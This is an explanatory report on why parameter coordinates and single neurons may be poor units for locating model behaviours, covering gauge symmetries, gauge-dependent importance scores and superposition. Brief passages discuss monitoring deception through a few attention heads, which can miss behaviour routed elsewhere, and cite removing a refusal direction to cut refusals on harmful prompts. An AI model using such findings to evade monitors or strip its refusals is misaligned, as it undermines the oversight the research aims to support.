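# Why parameter coordinates may be the wrong basis for locating model behaviors

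## What it means to locate a behavior in a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of this research is localization, which means attributing a behavior to a part of the network. That part can be a handful of weights, a neuron, a direction in the space of internal values, or a whole component. Behaviors range from recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle to refusing a dangerous request. Many studies report a list of positions in the stored model, such as "neuron 512 in layer 9". Researchers disagree about whether such a list describes the mechanism itself or only the coordinates in which training happened to express it.

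### Weights, neurons and activations

A feedforward layer is the simplest place to start. It computes

y = W2 f(W1 x)

where x is the input, a list of numbers (a vector), W1 and W2 are tables of numbers (matrices), and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice of f, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The entries of W1 and W2 are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. A parameter coordinate is a single weight, or a single entry of a bias (a constant that some layers add), identified by its position, such as row 40, column 7 of W1 in layer 9. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes on a particular input, so activations change with the input.

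A neuron is one hidden unit of the layer. Neuron j consists of row j of W1 (its incoming weights), the function f, and column j of W2 (its outgoing weights). Suppose the incoming weights are (1, −2). On the input (5, 1) the weighted sum is 5 − 2 = 3, ReLU leaves the 3 alone, and the layer adds 3 times the neuron's outgoing weights to y. On the input (1, 1) the sum is −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and the neuron adds nothing. The output y is the sum of all these contributions. One can therefore treat the incoming weights as a pattern detector and the outgoing weights as what the layer adds when the pattern turns up, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. (They write vectors as rows, which swaps the roles of rows and columns.)

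A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, since it is just the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with feedforward layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token to another. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another, the value matrix extracts the information to carry over, and the output matrix maps it back into the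 residual stream. The feedforward layer then processes each token separately, using the formula above or a variant with an extra gating matrix. Before each layer, a normalization step rescales the vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, common in recent models, only divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain.

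### Three claims under one word

"This part is responsible for refusal" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the part changes when the behavior occurs. To test this for refusal, a researcher records activations on prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, and looks for a difference, often by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the behavior from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network may drive both the activations and the refusal. The size of an activation is no better a guide, because a later layer may cancel a large one, as Zhang,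 Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the methods.

A stronger claim is that the part causes the behavior, and to test it the researcher has to intervene on the part. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) states that a unit matters if perturbing it changes the relevant behavior, whether the unit is a parameter in a weight matrix or a neuron's activation. Ablation removes or zeroes the part, while activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different run. Causal tracing, a form of patching, can for example add noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restore the original activations one site at a time to find which ones bring the answer back. These methods give causal evidence, but only for the prompts and the kind of intervention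 that the researcher tried. Other routes through the network may produce the same behavior, so a part can be sufficient without being necessary or unique.

Locating a behavior can also mean claiming that editing a particular part of the network will change the behavior and little else. This claim matters most to anyone who wants to change a model. It predicts how the altered network will respond to untried prompts, so it depends on the edit as well as the location. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with editing success in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers that tracing ranked highest were also the best ones to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing picked out. Faulty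 localization does not explain the low correlation, since three different methods of locating factual recall in Dream agreed closely with one another.

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, found a similar gap after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). Asiaee copied activations from fine-tuned versions of a small language model, Pythia-410M, into the original. Patching 5 of 408 components recovered 93% of the gain in answer likelihood on a general-knowledge test and all of it on biomedical questions, but only 34% on school mathematics. Asiaee then trained small weight updates in the transformer blocks whose attention heads had high patching scores, and equally large updates in random blocks. The high-scoring blocks had no clear advantage on the first two tasks and did slightly worse on mathematics. This is not quite a fair test of localization, because the choice of blocks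 ignored feedforward layers, which were among the components that mattered most.

A successful edit does not establish where a behavior is located either. Researchers commonly find a candidate site by some heuristic, edit it, and take the expected change in behavior as confirmation. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that inference on truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used probing to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and with a standard steering method, edits at those heads clearly beat edits at random ones. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did just as well as the 16 chosen ones, and both came close to the effect of training every head. Among 24 single heads drawn at random, 5 were as effective on their own. The original advantage seems to have come from the steering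 method, which used the same activation statistics as the probe.

Published wording often blurs these differences. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

### One vector in two coordinate systems

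So far this report has treated "neuron 512" as an unproblematic name. A piece of a network with two hidden units can show the difficulty with such names. For now it has no nonlinearity, so y = W2 W1 x. On some input, the hidden vector h = W1 x is (3, 1).

The coordinates (3, 1) of h depend on a basis, a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to make any vector in exactly one way. Here the basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and h = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). If we use the basis (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead, the same vector has coordinates (2, 1), because 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1).

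If the outgoing weights W2 are (1, 2) in the original coordinates, the output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. In the new coordinates, these weights become (1, 3), and the output is still 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. In general, let D be the matrix that converts old coordinates into new ones, and D⁻¹ the matrix that undoes D. Replacing W1 with D W1 and W2 with W2 D⁻¹ doesn't change what the network computes, because D⁻¹ and D cancel.

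A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same on every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all inputs x, where f is now the whole network, θ is its weights and g is the transformation. A gauge, a term borrowed from physics, is one choice of internal coordinates among those that a symmetry makes equivalent. In the example, h is (3, 1) in one gauge and (2, 1) in the other.

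The output, 5, is invariant because it has the same value in both gauges. The hidden vector is equivariant, meaning it changes by a known rule (multiply by D), so we can translate it from one gauge to the other. The outgoing weights are also equivariant, under the rule "multiply by D⁻¹ on the right". *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines equivariance for a network's output, which changes predictably when the weights do, but the idea applies equally to internal vectors and to edits.

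Ablating hidden unit 1 has different effects in the two gauges, even though the two networks were identical on every input before the edit. In the first gauge, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1) and the output drops from 5 to 2, while in the second, (2, 1) becomes (0, 1) and the output drops from 5 to 3. To get the same result in both, we have to translate the edit along with the weights. "Set unit 1 to zero" in the first gauge corresponds to "set unit 1 to minus unit 2" in the second, which gives (−1, 1) and an output of 2, but no longer looks like an ablation of one unit.

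Angles between vectors can also change. The vector (1, −3) is perpendicular to h in the first gauge, but in the second it becomes (4, −3), at about 63 degrees to h. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible map of this kind before the last layer of a small digit classifier and adjusted that layer's weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors, a standard measure of how similarly a network treats two inputs, shifted by 0.13 on average.

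Real networks allow less freedom than the example because a nonlinearity between W1 and W2 rules out most choices of D, but some freedom always remains, such as reordering the neurons of a layer. Sweeney (2026) notes in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that coordinate 17 of one transformer's residual stream can be minus coordinate 203 of another's, even though both models compute exactly the same function. Copying an edit from the first model to the second then requires changing the index and flipping the sign. Sweeney concludes that the question "which neuron is this?" is ill-posed until someone specifies a gauge (a choice among the equivalent coordinate systems).

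### What safety work needs from a location

AI safety researchers want to locate behaviors so that they can monitor and control them. If they knew which part of a model carries deception, for example, or knowledge of how to make a weapon, they could watch that part while the model runs (monitoring), push its activations in a chosen direction (steering), change the weights to alter how the model behaves from then on (editing), or remove the capability so thoroughly that a little further training does not bring it back (removal).

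These uses do not all need the same kind of claim. Steering can succeed at one of many equally good sites. In monitoring, if the behavior can also run through unmonitored heads, failing to detect it in the monitored ones is weak evidence that it is absent. Wang and Veitch therefore argue that monitoring truthfulness through a small set of heads would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary. The uses also differ in how much they depend on coordinates. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier still works if an invertible linear map has mixed all the coordinates, and steering needs only the right group of dimensions, whereas knowledge editing needs the individual elements.

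Some researchers doubt that weights and neurons are the right elements for locating behaviors, because symmetries make the names of coordinates arbitrary and because superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, leaves single neurons serving several purposes. Defenders of trained coordinates reply that the nonlinearity and the training process distinguish some bases from others, so neurons can still be meaningful. Other researchers describe behaviors by directions in activation space, whether or not these align with neurons. A more recent proposal splits the weights themselves into learned directions, each meant to carry out one mechanism. Some also argue for describing a network only by quantities that stay the same across all equivalent ways of writing it.

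These views differ on whether a location in the chosen description predicts what an edit there will do, whether it still holds after changes to the model such as fine-tuning, and whether anyone has built a dependable safety intervention on it.

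## The case that coordinates are arbitrary names

The case against locating behaviors in particular weights or neurons is based on the symmetries of a network's weights. If two sets of weights compute the same function, any property that differs between them is not a property of the function. How much this weakens a claim that certain neurons produce a behavior depends on which symmetries the network has. In a transformer, these differ between the feedforward layers, the attention heads and the residual stream.

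### Feedforward neurons

A feedforward layer sums the contributions of its neurons, so their order does not affect its output. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W1 with P W1 and W2 with W2 P⁻¹ renumbers the neurons but keeps each one's incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 3,072 neurons, the usual width in a model with 110 million parameters, has 3,072! orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits. Attention heads can be reordered in the same way, because an attention layer also sums their outputs.

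A ReLU neuron allows rescaling as well. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing anything downstream. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) treats this as a gauge redundancy like those in physics. The equivalent settings of a neuron form a continuous curve in weight space, and the loss (the error that training reduces) is constant along it. GELU, the smoother activation function used in BERT and GPT-2, doesn't allow this rescaling, but the gated feedforward layers of Llama and Qwen allow a version of it. Each hidden unit in these layers multiplies a nonlinear gate by a plain weighted sum, and Sweeney shows that we can scale that sum by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and compensate in the outgoing weights.

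The tanh function, common in older networks, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of all of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights does not change the network's output. The same is not true of a ReLU neuron, because ReLU keeps 3 but turns −3 into 0.

All of these symmetries follow the pattern of the earlier two-unit example, but with a matrix D that never mixes two neurons. It can only change a neuron's index, scale or sign.

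### Attention heads

Inside an attention head, no nonlinearity stands between the query and key matrices, and the freedom is much greater. If we write vectors as rows, a token x has the query x W_Q and another token x′ has the key x′ W_K. The attention score between them is the dot product x W_Q W_Kᵀ x′ᵀ, up to a constant, so it depends on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix g, we can make the replacements

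W_Q → W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K → W_K gᵀ

because the product becomes W_Q g⁻¹ g W_Kᵀ, and g cancels. The value and output matrices allow the same move, with a g of their own:

W_V → W_V g⁻¹ and W_O → g W_O.

Such a matrix can rotate, stretch and mix the head's internal dimensions. Nothing in the function distinguishes "dimension 5 of this head's query" from any other direction in the same space.

These changes of basis and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of standard attention if the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026, *Functional Equivalence in Attention*). Almost all weight settings meet these conditions. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves a similar result and checks it on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations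 in the symmetry group it identifies preserved the models' outputs to machine precision, while others produced large errors.

Many current models have less freedom than this because they use rotary position encoding, which encodes the distance between tokens. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes x W_Q R W_Kᵀ x′ᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. To preserve the score, g⁻¹ R g must equal R at every distance, so g must commute with all the rotations. In each two-dimensional plane, the matrices that commute with them are rotations combined with a scaling, which is equivalent to multiplying by a nonzero complex number.

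Rotary encoding reduces a head's query-key freedom from d² real numbers to d, or d/2 complex numbers, where d is the head's dimension. With d = 64, the drop is from 4,096 to 64. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) accordingly describes rotary encoding as a gauge reduction. The architecture now identifies each pair of query-key coordinates by its rotation speed, but the two axes within the pair remain arbitrary. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom because rotary encoding does not act on them.

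### The residual stream

All layers share the residual stream, so changing its coordinates requires changes throughout the model. Suppose each residual vector h becomes hG, where G is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). The matrices that read from the stream must then undo G, and those that write to it must apply G. The matrices alone would allow any orthogonal G, but the normalization steps rule out most of them.

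RMSNorm divides h = (7, 1) by its root mean square, √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and gives (1.4, 0.2). If we flip the sign of the second coordinate, (7, −1) gives (1.4, −0.2). The same sign flips in the output, and the next matrix can compensate. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which turns (7, 1) into (3, −3), and then divides by the standard deviation to give (1, −1). For the flip to be harmless, (7, −1) would have to become (1, 1), but LayerNorm turns it into (4, −4) and then (1, −1) again. Flipping both signs is harmless, since (−7, −1) becomes (−1, 1). Sweeney proves that, in general, the symmetries that remain under LayerNorm are the permutations of the coordinates, up to one global sign, while those that remain under RMSNorm are the signed permutations, in which each coordinate can also flip independently.

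Other rotations fail because of the learned gains. Suppose two coordinates have gains 2 and 1, so the layer doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, that operation becomes a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and entries of size 0.5 off it. The model can't represent this matrix with its gains because it stores only diagonal entries. A rotation could still mix two coordinates if their gains were equal in every normalization layer. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and found none, although in one model as many as 345 coordinates shared a gain within a single layer.

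We can remove this obstacle by multiplying the gains into the weight matrices that read the normalized vector and setting the gains themselves to 1. The model still computes the same function, and because a rotation does not change a vector's length, rotating the vector before RMSNorm now gives the same result as rotating it after. Two compression methods use this property. SliceGPT rotates the stream before deleting rows and columns of the weight matrices, and QuaRot rotates it to spread out unusually large values so that 4-bit numbers suffice. Which residual coordinates count as equivalent therefore depends partly on where we choose to store the gains.

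Rotating the residual stream leaves the activations of feedforward neurons exactly the same, because the neurons' incoming weights rotate with it. "Coordinate 512 of the residual stream" and "neuron 512" are therefore subject to separate symmetries, and a researcher who publishes both kinds of index has to use a separate convention for each to choose among equivalent sets of weights.

### How much freedom there is

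Permutations and sign flips jump between separate points in weight space, but changes of basis inside a head are continuous, so we can count their dimensions. An invertible 64 × 64 matrix has 64² free entries. A model with 110 million parameters typically has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head allows one such matrix for its queries and keys and one for its values and outputs:

12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648.

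This matches the figure of over 1.1 million redundant dimensions that Wang and Wang give for a model of that size. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, Van Nierop (2024) counts 1,473,409 for the smallest GPT-2. The extra 293,761 dimensions are rotations of its 768-dimensional residual stream that keep the all-ones vector fixed, as LayerNorm's mean subtraction requires. These rotations are exact symmetries only once LayerNorm's gains have been moved into the neighboring weights.

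Rotary encoding would cut the attention count for a model of the same shape to 12 × 12 × (64 + 64²) = 599,040. Van Nierop's estimate of 201 million for the largest LLaMA model is too high because it doesn't include this reduction, although LLaMA uses rotary encoding. With 80 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128 per layer, the model has about 85 million redundant dimensions in its attention layers, not the 168 million given by the formula.

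The count, about 1% of the parameters, is the number of independent ways to move through weight space without changing the function. A single move can alter a much larger share of the weights. The attention matrices of the 110-million-parameter model hold about 28 million weights, a quarter of the total, and a typical change of basis in every head alters practically all of them.

The list of known symmetries may also be incomplete. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, under known conditions, any two weight settings that give a tanh network the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. For example, the neurons ReLU(0x − 1) and ReLU(0x + 0) both output zero for every input, but no rescaling turns one into the other. For most other architectures, nobody knows whether the list is complete.

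*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) also studies a looser symmetry, which preserves the output only on a chosen batch of inputs. One hidden unit of a feedforward layer changes arbitrarily, and k other units, where k is the number of inputs in the batch, adjust their outgoing weights to compensate. A layer with H hidden units and input and output vectors of lengths n and m then has (H − k)(m + n) free dimensions. With 3,072 hidden units, vectors of length 768 and a batch of 100 token vectors, that is about 4.6 million free dimensions in a layer with 4.7 million weights. A small set of test prompts therefore does little to determine a large layer's weights. Networks related in this way generally behave differently on other inputs, so they do not compute the same function.

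### What happens to importance scores

Someone who works with a single stored model may not care that its neurons could have had other numbers, since "neuron 512" refers to one definite neuron in that file. Researchers usually choose which neurons to report by scoring them, however, and many scores depend on the gauge even within one file. A tiny network with one ReLU neuron,

y = 3 ReLU(2x),

computes the same function as

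y = 0.3 ReLU(20x).

On the input x = 1, both versions output 6. The incoming weight is 2 in the first version and 20 in the second, so a ranking by weight size would place the neuron very differently. Its activation also grows from 2 to 20. The gradient for the incoming weight, which measures how much the output changes per unit change in that weight, falls from 3 to 0.3. Multiplying the gradient by the weight cancels the scale, because 3 × 2 and 0.3 × 20 are both 6.

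Gradient times weight might therefore look like a safe score, but it fails inside an attention head. Take a head with two internal dimensions, and let the input vectors be the single number 1, so that the query and key are simply the entries of W_Q and W_K. If the query is (1, 0) and the key is (3, 0), the attention score, also called a logit, is

1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3 + 0 = 3.

Now change the basis with the matrix g⁻¹ whose rows are (1, 1) and (7, 10). The query becomes (1, 1), the key becomes (10, −7), and the logit is

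1 × 10 + 1 × (−7) = 10 − 7 = 3.

The gradient of the logit with respect to each query weight is the matching entry of the key, so gradient times weight for the two entries of W_Q is (3, 0) in the first gauge and (10, −7) in the second. A researcher would call the second dimension irrelevant in the first gauge and important in the second. Removing that dimension supports both conclusions, since the logit stays at 3 in the first gauge but rises to 10 in the second.

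The entries sum to 3 in both bases, and would in any other. The sum measures how the logit responds when we scale the whole matrix by a common factor, and that scaling has the same effect in any basis. The entries must be added with their signs, because their absolute values sum to 3 in the first basis and 17 in the second.

The table shows which scores stay the same under each symmetry. For relabeling, this means that each unit keeps its score when it is renamed. Rescaling here means multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, or doing the same with a head's queries and keys.

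| Importance score | Relabeling and sign flips | Rescaling | Change of basis inside a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a weight | Yes | No | No |
| Size of a gradient | Yes | No | No |
| Size of an activation | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient × weight, single entry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient × activation, single coordinate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient × weight, signed sum over a matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
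| Effect of zeroing one coordinate inside a head | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of zeroing a whole neuron or head | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested what this means for pruning, which removes the parts of a model that score lowest. Kim rewrote trained models by rescaling queries against keys in each head, checked that the predictions had not changed, and ranked the heads again by gradient size. In 66 comparisons on text classifiers, the old and new top three had a median of one head in common. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, on a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the two rankings disagreed about 4 of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing.

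Kim proves that rescaling can produce every possible ranking of the heads without changing any output. If a and b are the squared sizes of a head's query and key gradients, rescaling by c turns their combined squared score into ac² + b/c². This expression has a minimum of 2√(ab), where the two terms are equal, but no maximum, so rescaling can raise any head's score above any other's.

In eight public models, Kim could balance the paired matrices with scale factors between 0.84 and 1.08, so trained models are not that lopsided on their own. Even so, the mildest rescalings in the study changed rankings and pruning choices. Compression tools routinely make such rewritings, rescaling adjacent weight matrices or rotating the residual stream before another tool ranks the parts by gradient. In all of Kim's tests, several remedies gave identical decisions before and after rewriting, including balancing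 the matrices before measuring and scoring a head by how removing it changes the output.

The same problem arises with weight changes from fine-tuning. LoRA stores the change as a product BA of two thin matrices, so researchers might look for a behavior in one of its r numbered components. But BG and G⁻¹A give the same product for any invertible r × r matrix G. Kim proves that, depending on G, deleting one numbered component can change the product by any amount above a fixed minimum, even though the adapter behaves the same for every G before the deletion.

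### Relabeling a working model

These symmetries also provide a direct test of published locations. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) explains that because the inputs and outputs stay fixed, any change in a measurement must come from its dependence on hidden coordinates. In June 2026, Sweeney applied this kind of test to methods that report lists of coordinates. In each test, Sweeney rewrote a model with a random permitted relabeling, checked its outputs, reran the method and compared the two lists, first as they stood and then after translating the names.

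The rewriting changed the outputs only by rounding error. Across seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, the largest change in any logit (a model's raw score for a possible output) was about 0.0001. To confirm that the check could detect a rewriting that does alter outputs, Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, where LayerNorm makes such flips change the result, and the logits shifted by as much as 106.

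The lists of names, however, had almost nothing in common. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, Sweeney computed steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal and listed the ten largest coordinates of each. Averaged over layers, the original and relabeled lists shared 0.05 coordinates out of 10 for sentiment and none for the other two, although the translated vectors steered the relabeled model just as strongly. In four language models, the original and relabeled lists of the ten coordinates with the highest gradient times activation had no overlap before translation and matched completely after it. The lists for the refusal direction in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model also matched completely after translation. Removing that direction cut refusals from 20 out of 20 harmful prompts to 3, which shows that it affected the model's behavior.

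The overlap of 0.05 coordinates matches chance, since two random sets of ten from TinyLlama's 2,048 residual coordinates share 10 × 10/2,048, or about 0.05, on average. This result follows from the algebra and would have been the same for any method that reports coordinate indices, whether or not the method finds anything real. Beyond the algebra, the experiment checks that the symmetries are exact in real models and that the translation rules work in practice.

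Those rules matter for edits as well as for lists. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter that raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on film reviews from 52.5% to 94.5%, then relabeled the base model's coordinates by changing their order and signs. The unchanged adapter reached only 62.2% on the relabeled model. Correcting the adapter for the new order but not the signs gave 52.3%, no better than using no adapter, while correcting for both gave 94.4%.

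### The precedent of flat minima

Researchers ran into the same problem earlier, when debating why networks generalize. A popular idea is that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. In the one-neuron example, suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 6 and the loss is the squared error. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight of 3 ReLU(2x) changes the output to 6.2 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.04. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight of 0.3 ReLU(20x) changes the output to 8 and raises the loss from 0 to 4. The two networks compute the same function, but the second network's minimum is a hundred times sharper in that direction.

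*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that reparameterization can change sharpness in this way, which made flatness in raw weight space hard to interpret. The loss is also constant along every continuous symmetry, so some directions look perfectly flat only because moving along them doesn't change the function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that flatness is an intrinsic property only after one removes those directions.

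The original measurements of flatness depended on the coordinates, so researchers looked for versions that rescaling cannot change. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* proves links between one such version and generalization. Some researchers hope to do the same for localization, using quantities that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as certain products of weights.

### Names and structure

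The same caution applies to neurons. Sweeney's lists agreed completely after translation because they picked out the same parts of the model under different names. A relabeling test can therefore show that a name has no meaning unless the gauge is specified, but it gives no reason to doubt that the named part does what the researcher found it to do.

The symmetries undermine claims about coordinates more in some parts of the model than in others. Suppose someone reports that zeroing a single feedforward neuron makes a model unable to name the capital of Ireland. Reordering, rescaling and sign flips all map that neuron to a single neuron with the same effect when zeroed, so if the claim is true in one gauge, it is true in all of them. A similar claim about one dimension inside an attention head can be true in one gauge and false in another, as the head with the two versions of its query shows.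 Residual coordinates fall in between. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only orthogonal changes that always turn an edit to a few coordinates into an edit to equally few. A claim that a behavior depends on three residual coordinates therefore stays true while the gains remain where training put them, but it can become false once someone absorbs the gains and rotates the stream.

A trained model may not end up in a random basis, even where it could compute the same function in any basis. The symmetries determine which sets of weights compute the same function, but not which of those sets training tends to reach. Adam, the most common training algorithm, adjusts each coordinate separately, so it can favor some bases over others.

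## The case that a neuron is not a single unit of function

Fixing a gauge determines which neuron "neuron 512" refers to, but not how many functions that neuron has. In the image classifier ResNet50, neuron 1929 of the second-to-last layer responds strongly to pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. Neuron 1506 responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Neurons like these are called polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues reported these two in 2024, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites them as typical of what researchers find when interpreting single neurons. Deleting neuron 1929 to stop the classifier from recognizing lipstick would probably also affect its recognition of boars, and renumbering or rescaling the neurons would not change that.

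A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this picture contains a floppy ear". Even if a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, its neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several features, if the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. A change of basis then gives every feature its own coordinate. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so no basis can do this. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) points out that superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, but that they also form without it.

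### How features share dimensions

Suppose a network has to store two features in a single number h, and each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). It can write feature 1 as h = 1 and feature 2 as h = −1, then read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is present, both readings are correct, because ReLU turns the negative value into zero. When both are present, they cancel to h = 0, and both readings are wrongly 0.

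Whether sharing h gives a lower error than reserving it for feature 1 depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present independently with probability p, sharing produces a squared error of 2 when both are present, which happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². Reserving h for feature 1 produces an error of 1 whenever feature 2 is present, so the average error is p. At p = 0.01, the average error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with reserving, which is fifty times as large. At p = 0.5, the two are equal.

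An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When features use nearly perpendicular directions, an active feature slightly changes the readings for all the features that are not exactly perpendicular to it. A small negative bias before a ReLU can filter out this interference, as long as few features are active at once.

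Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such arrangements. Their model compresses a vector x of n features into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Each feature is zero with a set probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature. When only feature i is active, with value 1, the error is

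I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)².

The part before the sum shrinks as the model represents feature i better, and the sum is the interference with other features. If two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative, and with zero biases ReLU removes the interference.

When trained on dense data, a two-dimensional model of five features of differing importance represented the two most important features in one dimension each and dropped the rest. When trained on data with 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never used superposition.

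Nothing in this model favors one basis for h over another. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which turns its coordinates into neurons, features began to line up with them. In one experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. With dense features, every neuron handled a single feature. When each feature was active 1% of the time, some neurons handled a single feature and others handled a mix, and the most important features tended to have the single-feature neurons. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly mixed.

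Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly nearly all contain the same feature, so a researcher who inspects only those inputs would conclude that the neuron responds to that feature alone.

The researchers chose the synthetic features in these experiments themselves, but there is no agreed definition of a feature in real networks. Elhage and colleagues took a feature to be a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, which they admit is slightly circular. They expected real networks to also have a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure that the neat geometry would carry over.

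### Three features in a plane

For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−1/2, √3/2), v3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The table shows how much of each feature's squared length remains after three different edits.

| Edit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
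| Zero the first coordinate | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Zero the second coordinate | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Project out v2 | 75% | 0% | 75% |

Zeroing the first coordinate deletes feature 1 and removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two features. A researcher might well report that this coordinate stores feature 1, even though all three features use it. Zeroing the second coordinate leaves feature 1 intact but turns both v2 and v3 into (−1/2, 0), so the network can detect that one of features 2 and 3 is present but can't distinguish between them.

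Neither coordinate allows us to remove feature 2 alone. Projecting out its direction, which means subtracting from every vector its component along v2, does better. It turns v1 into

v1 − (v1 · v2) v2 = (3/4, √3/4),

which has a squared length of 3/4. In general, as Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show, removing one feature's direction leaves 1 − ρ² of another's squared length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Here ρ is −1/2. A better basis therefore reduces the damage to the other features without ending it.

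A slanted projection could delete feature 2 and keep feature 1 at full length, but it would not solve the problem either. Because v1 + v2 + v3 = 0, any linear edit that sends v2 to zero makes the other two features exact opposites, so they cancel completely when they occur together at equal strength. Before the edit, each would have registered at half strength in that case.

Samanta and colleagues measured this kind of damage in small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. In each one, 16 features share four dimensions, and two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions. Across 30 models, removing B's direction raised the average error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

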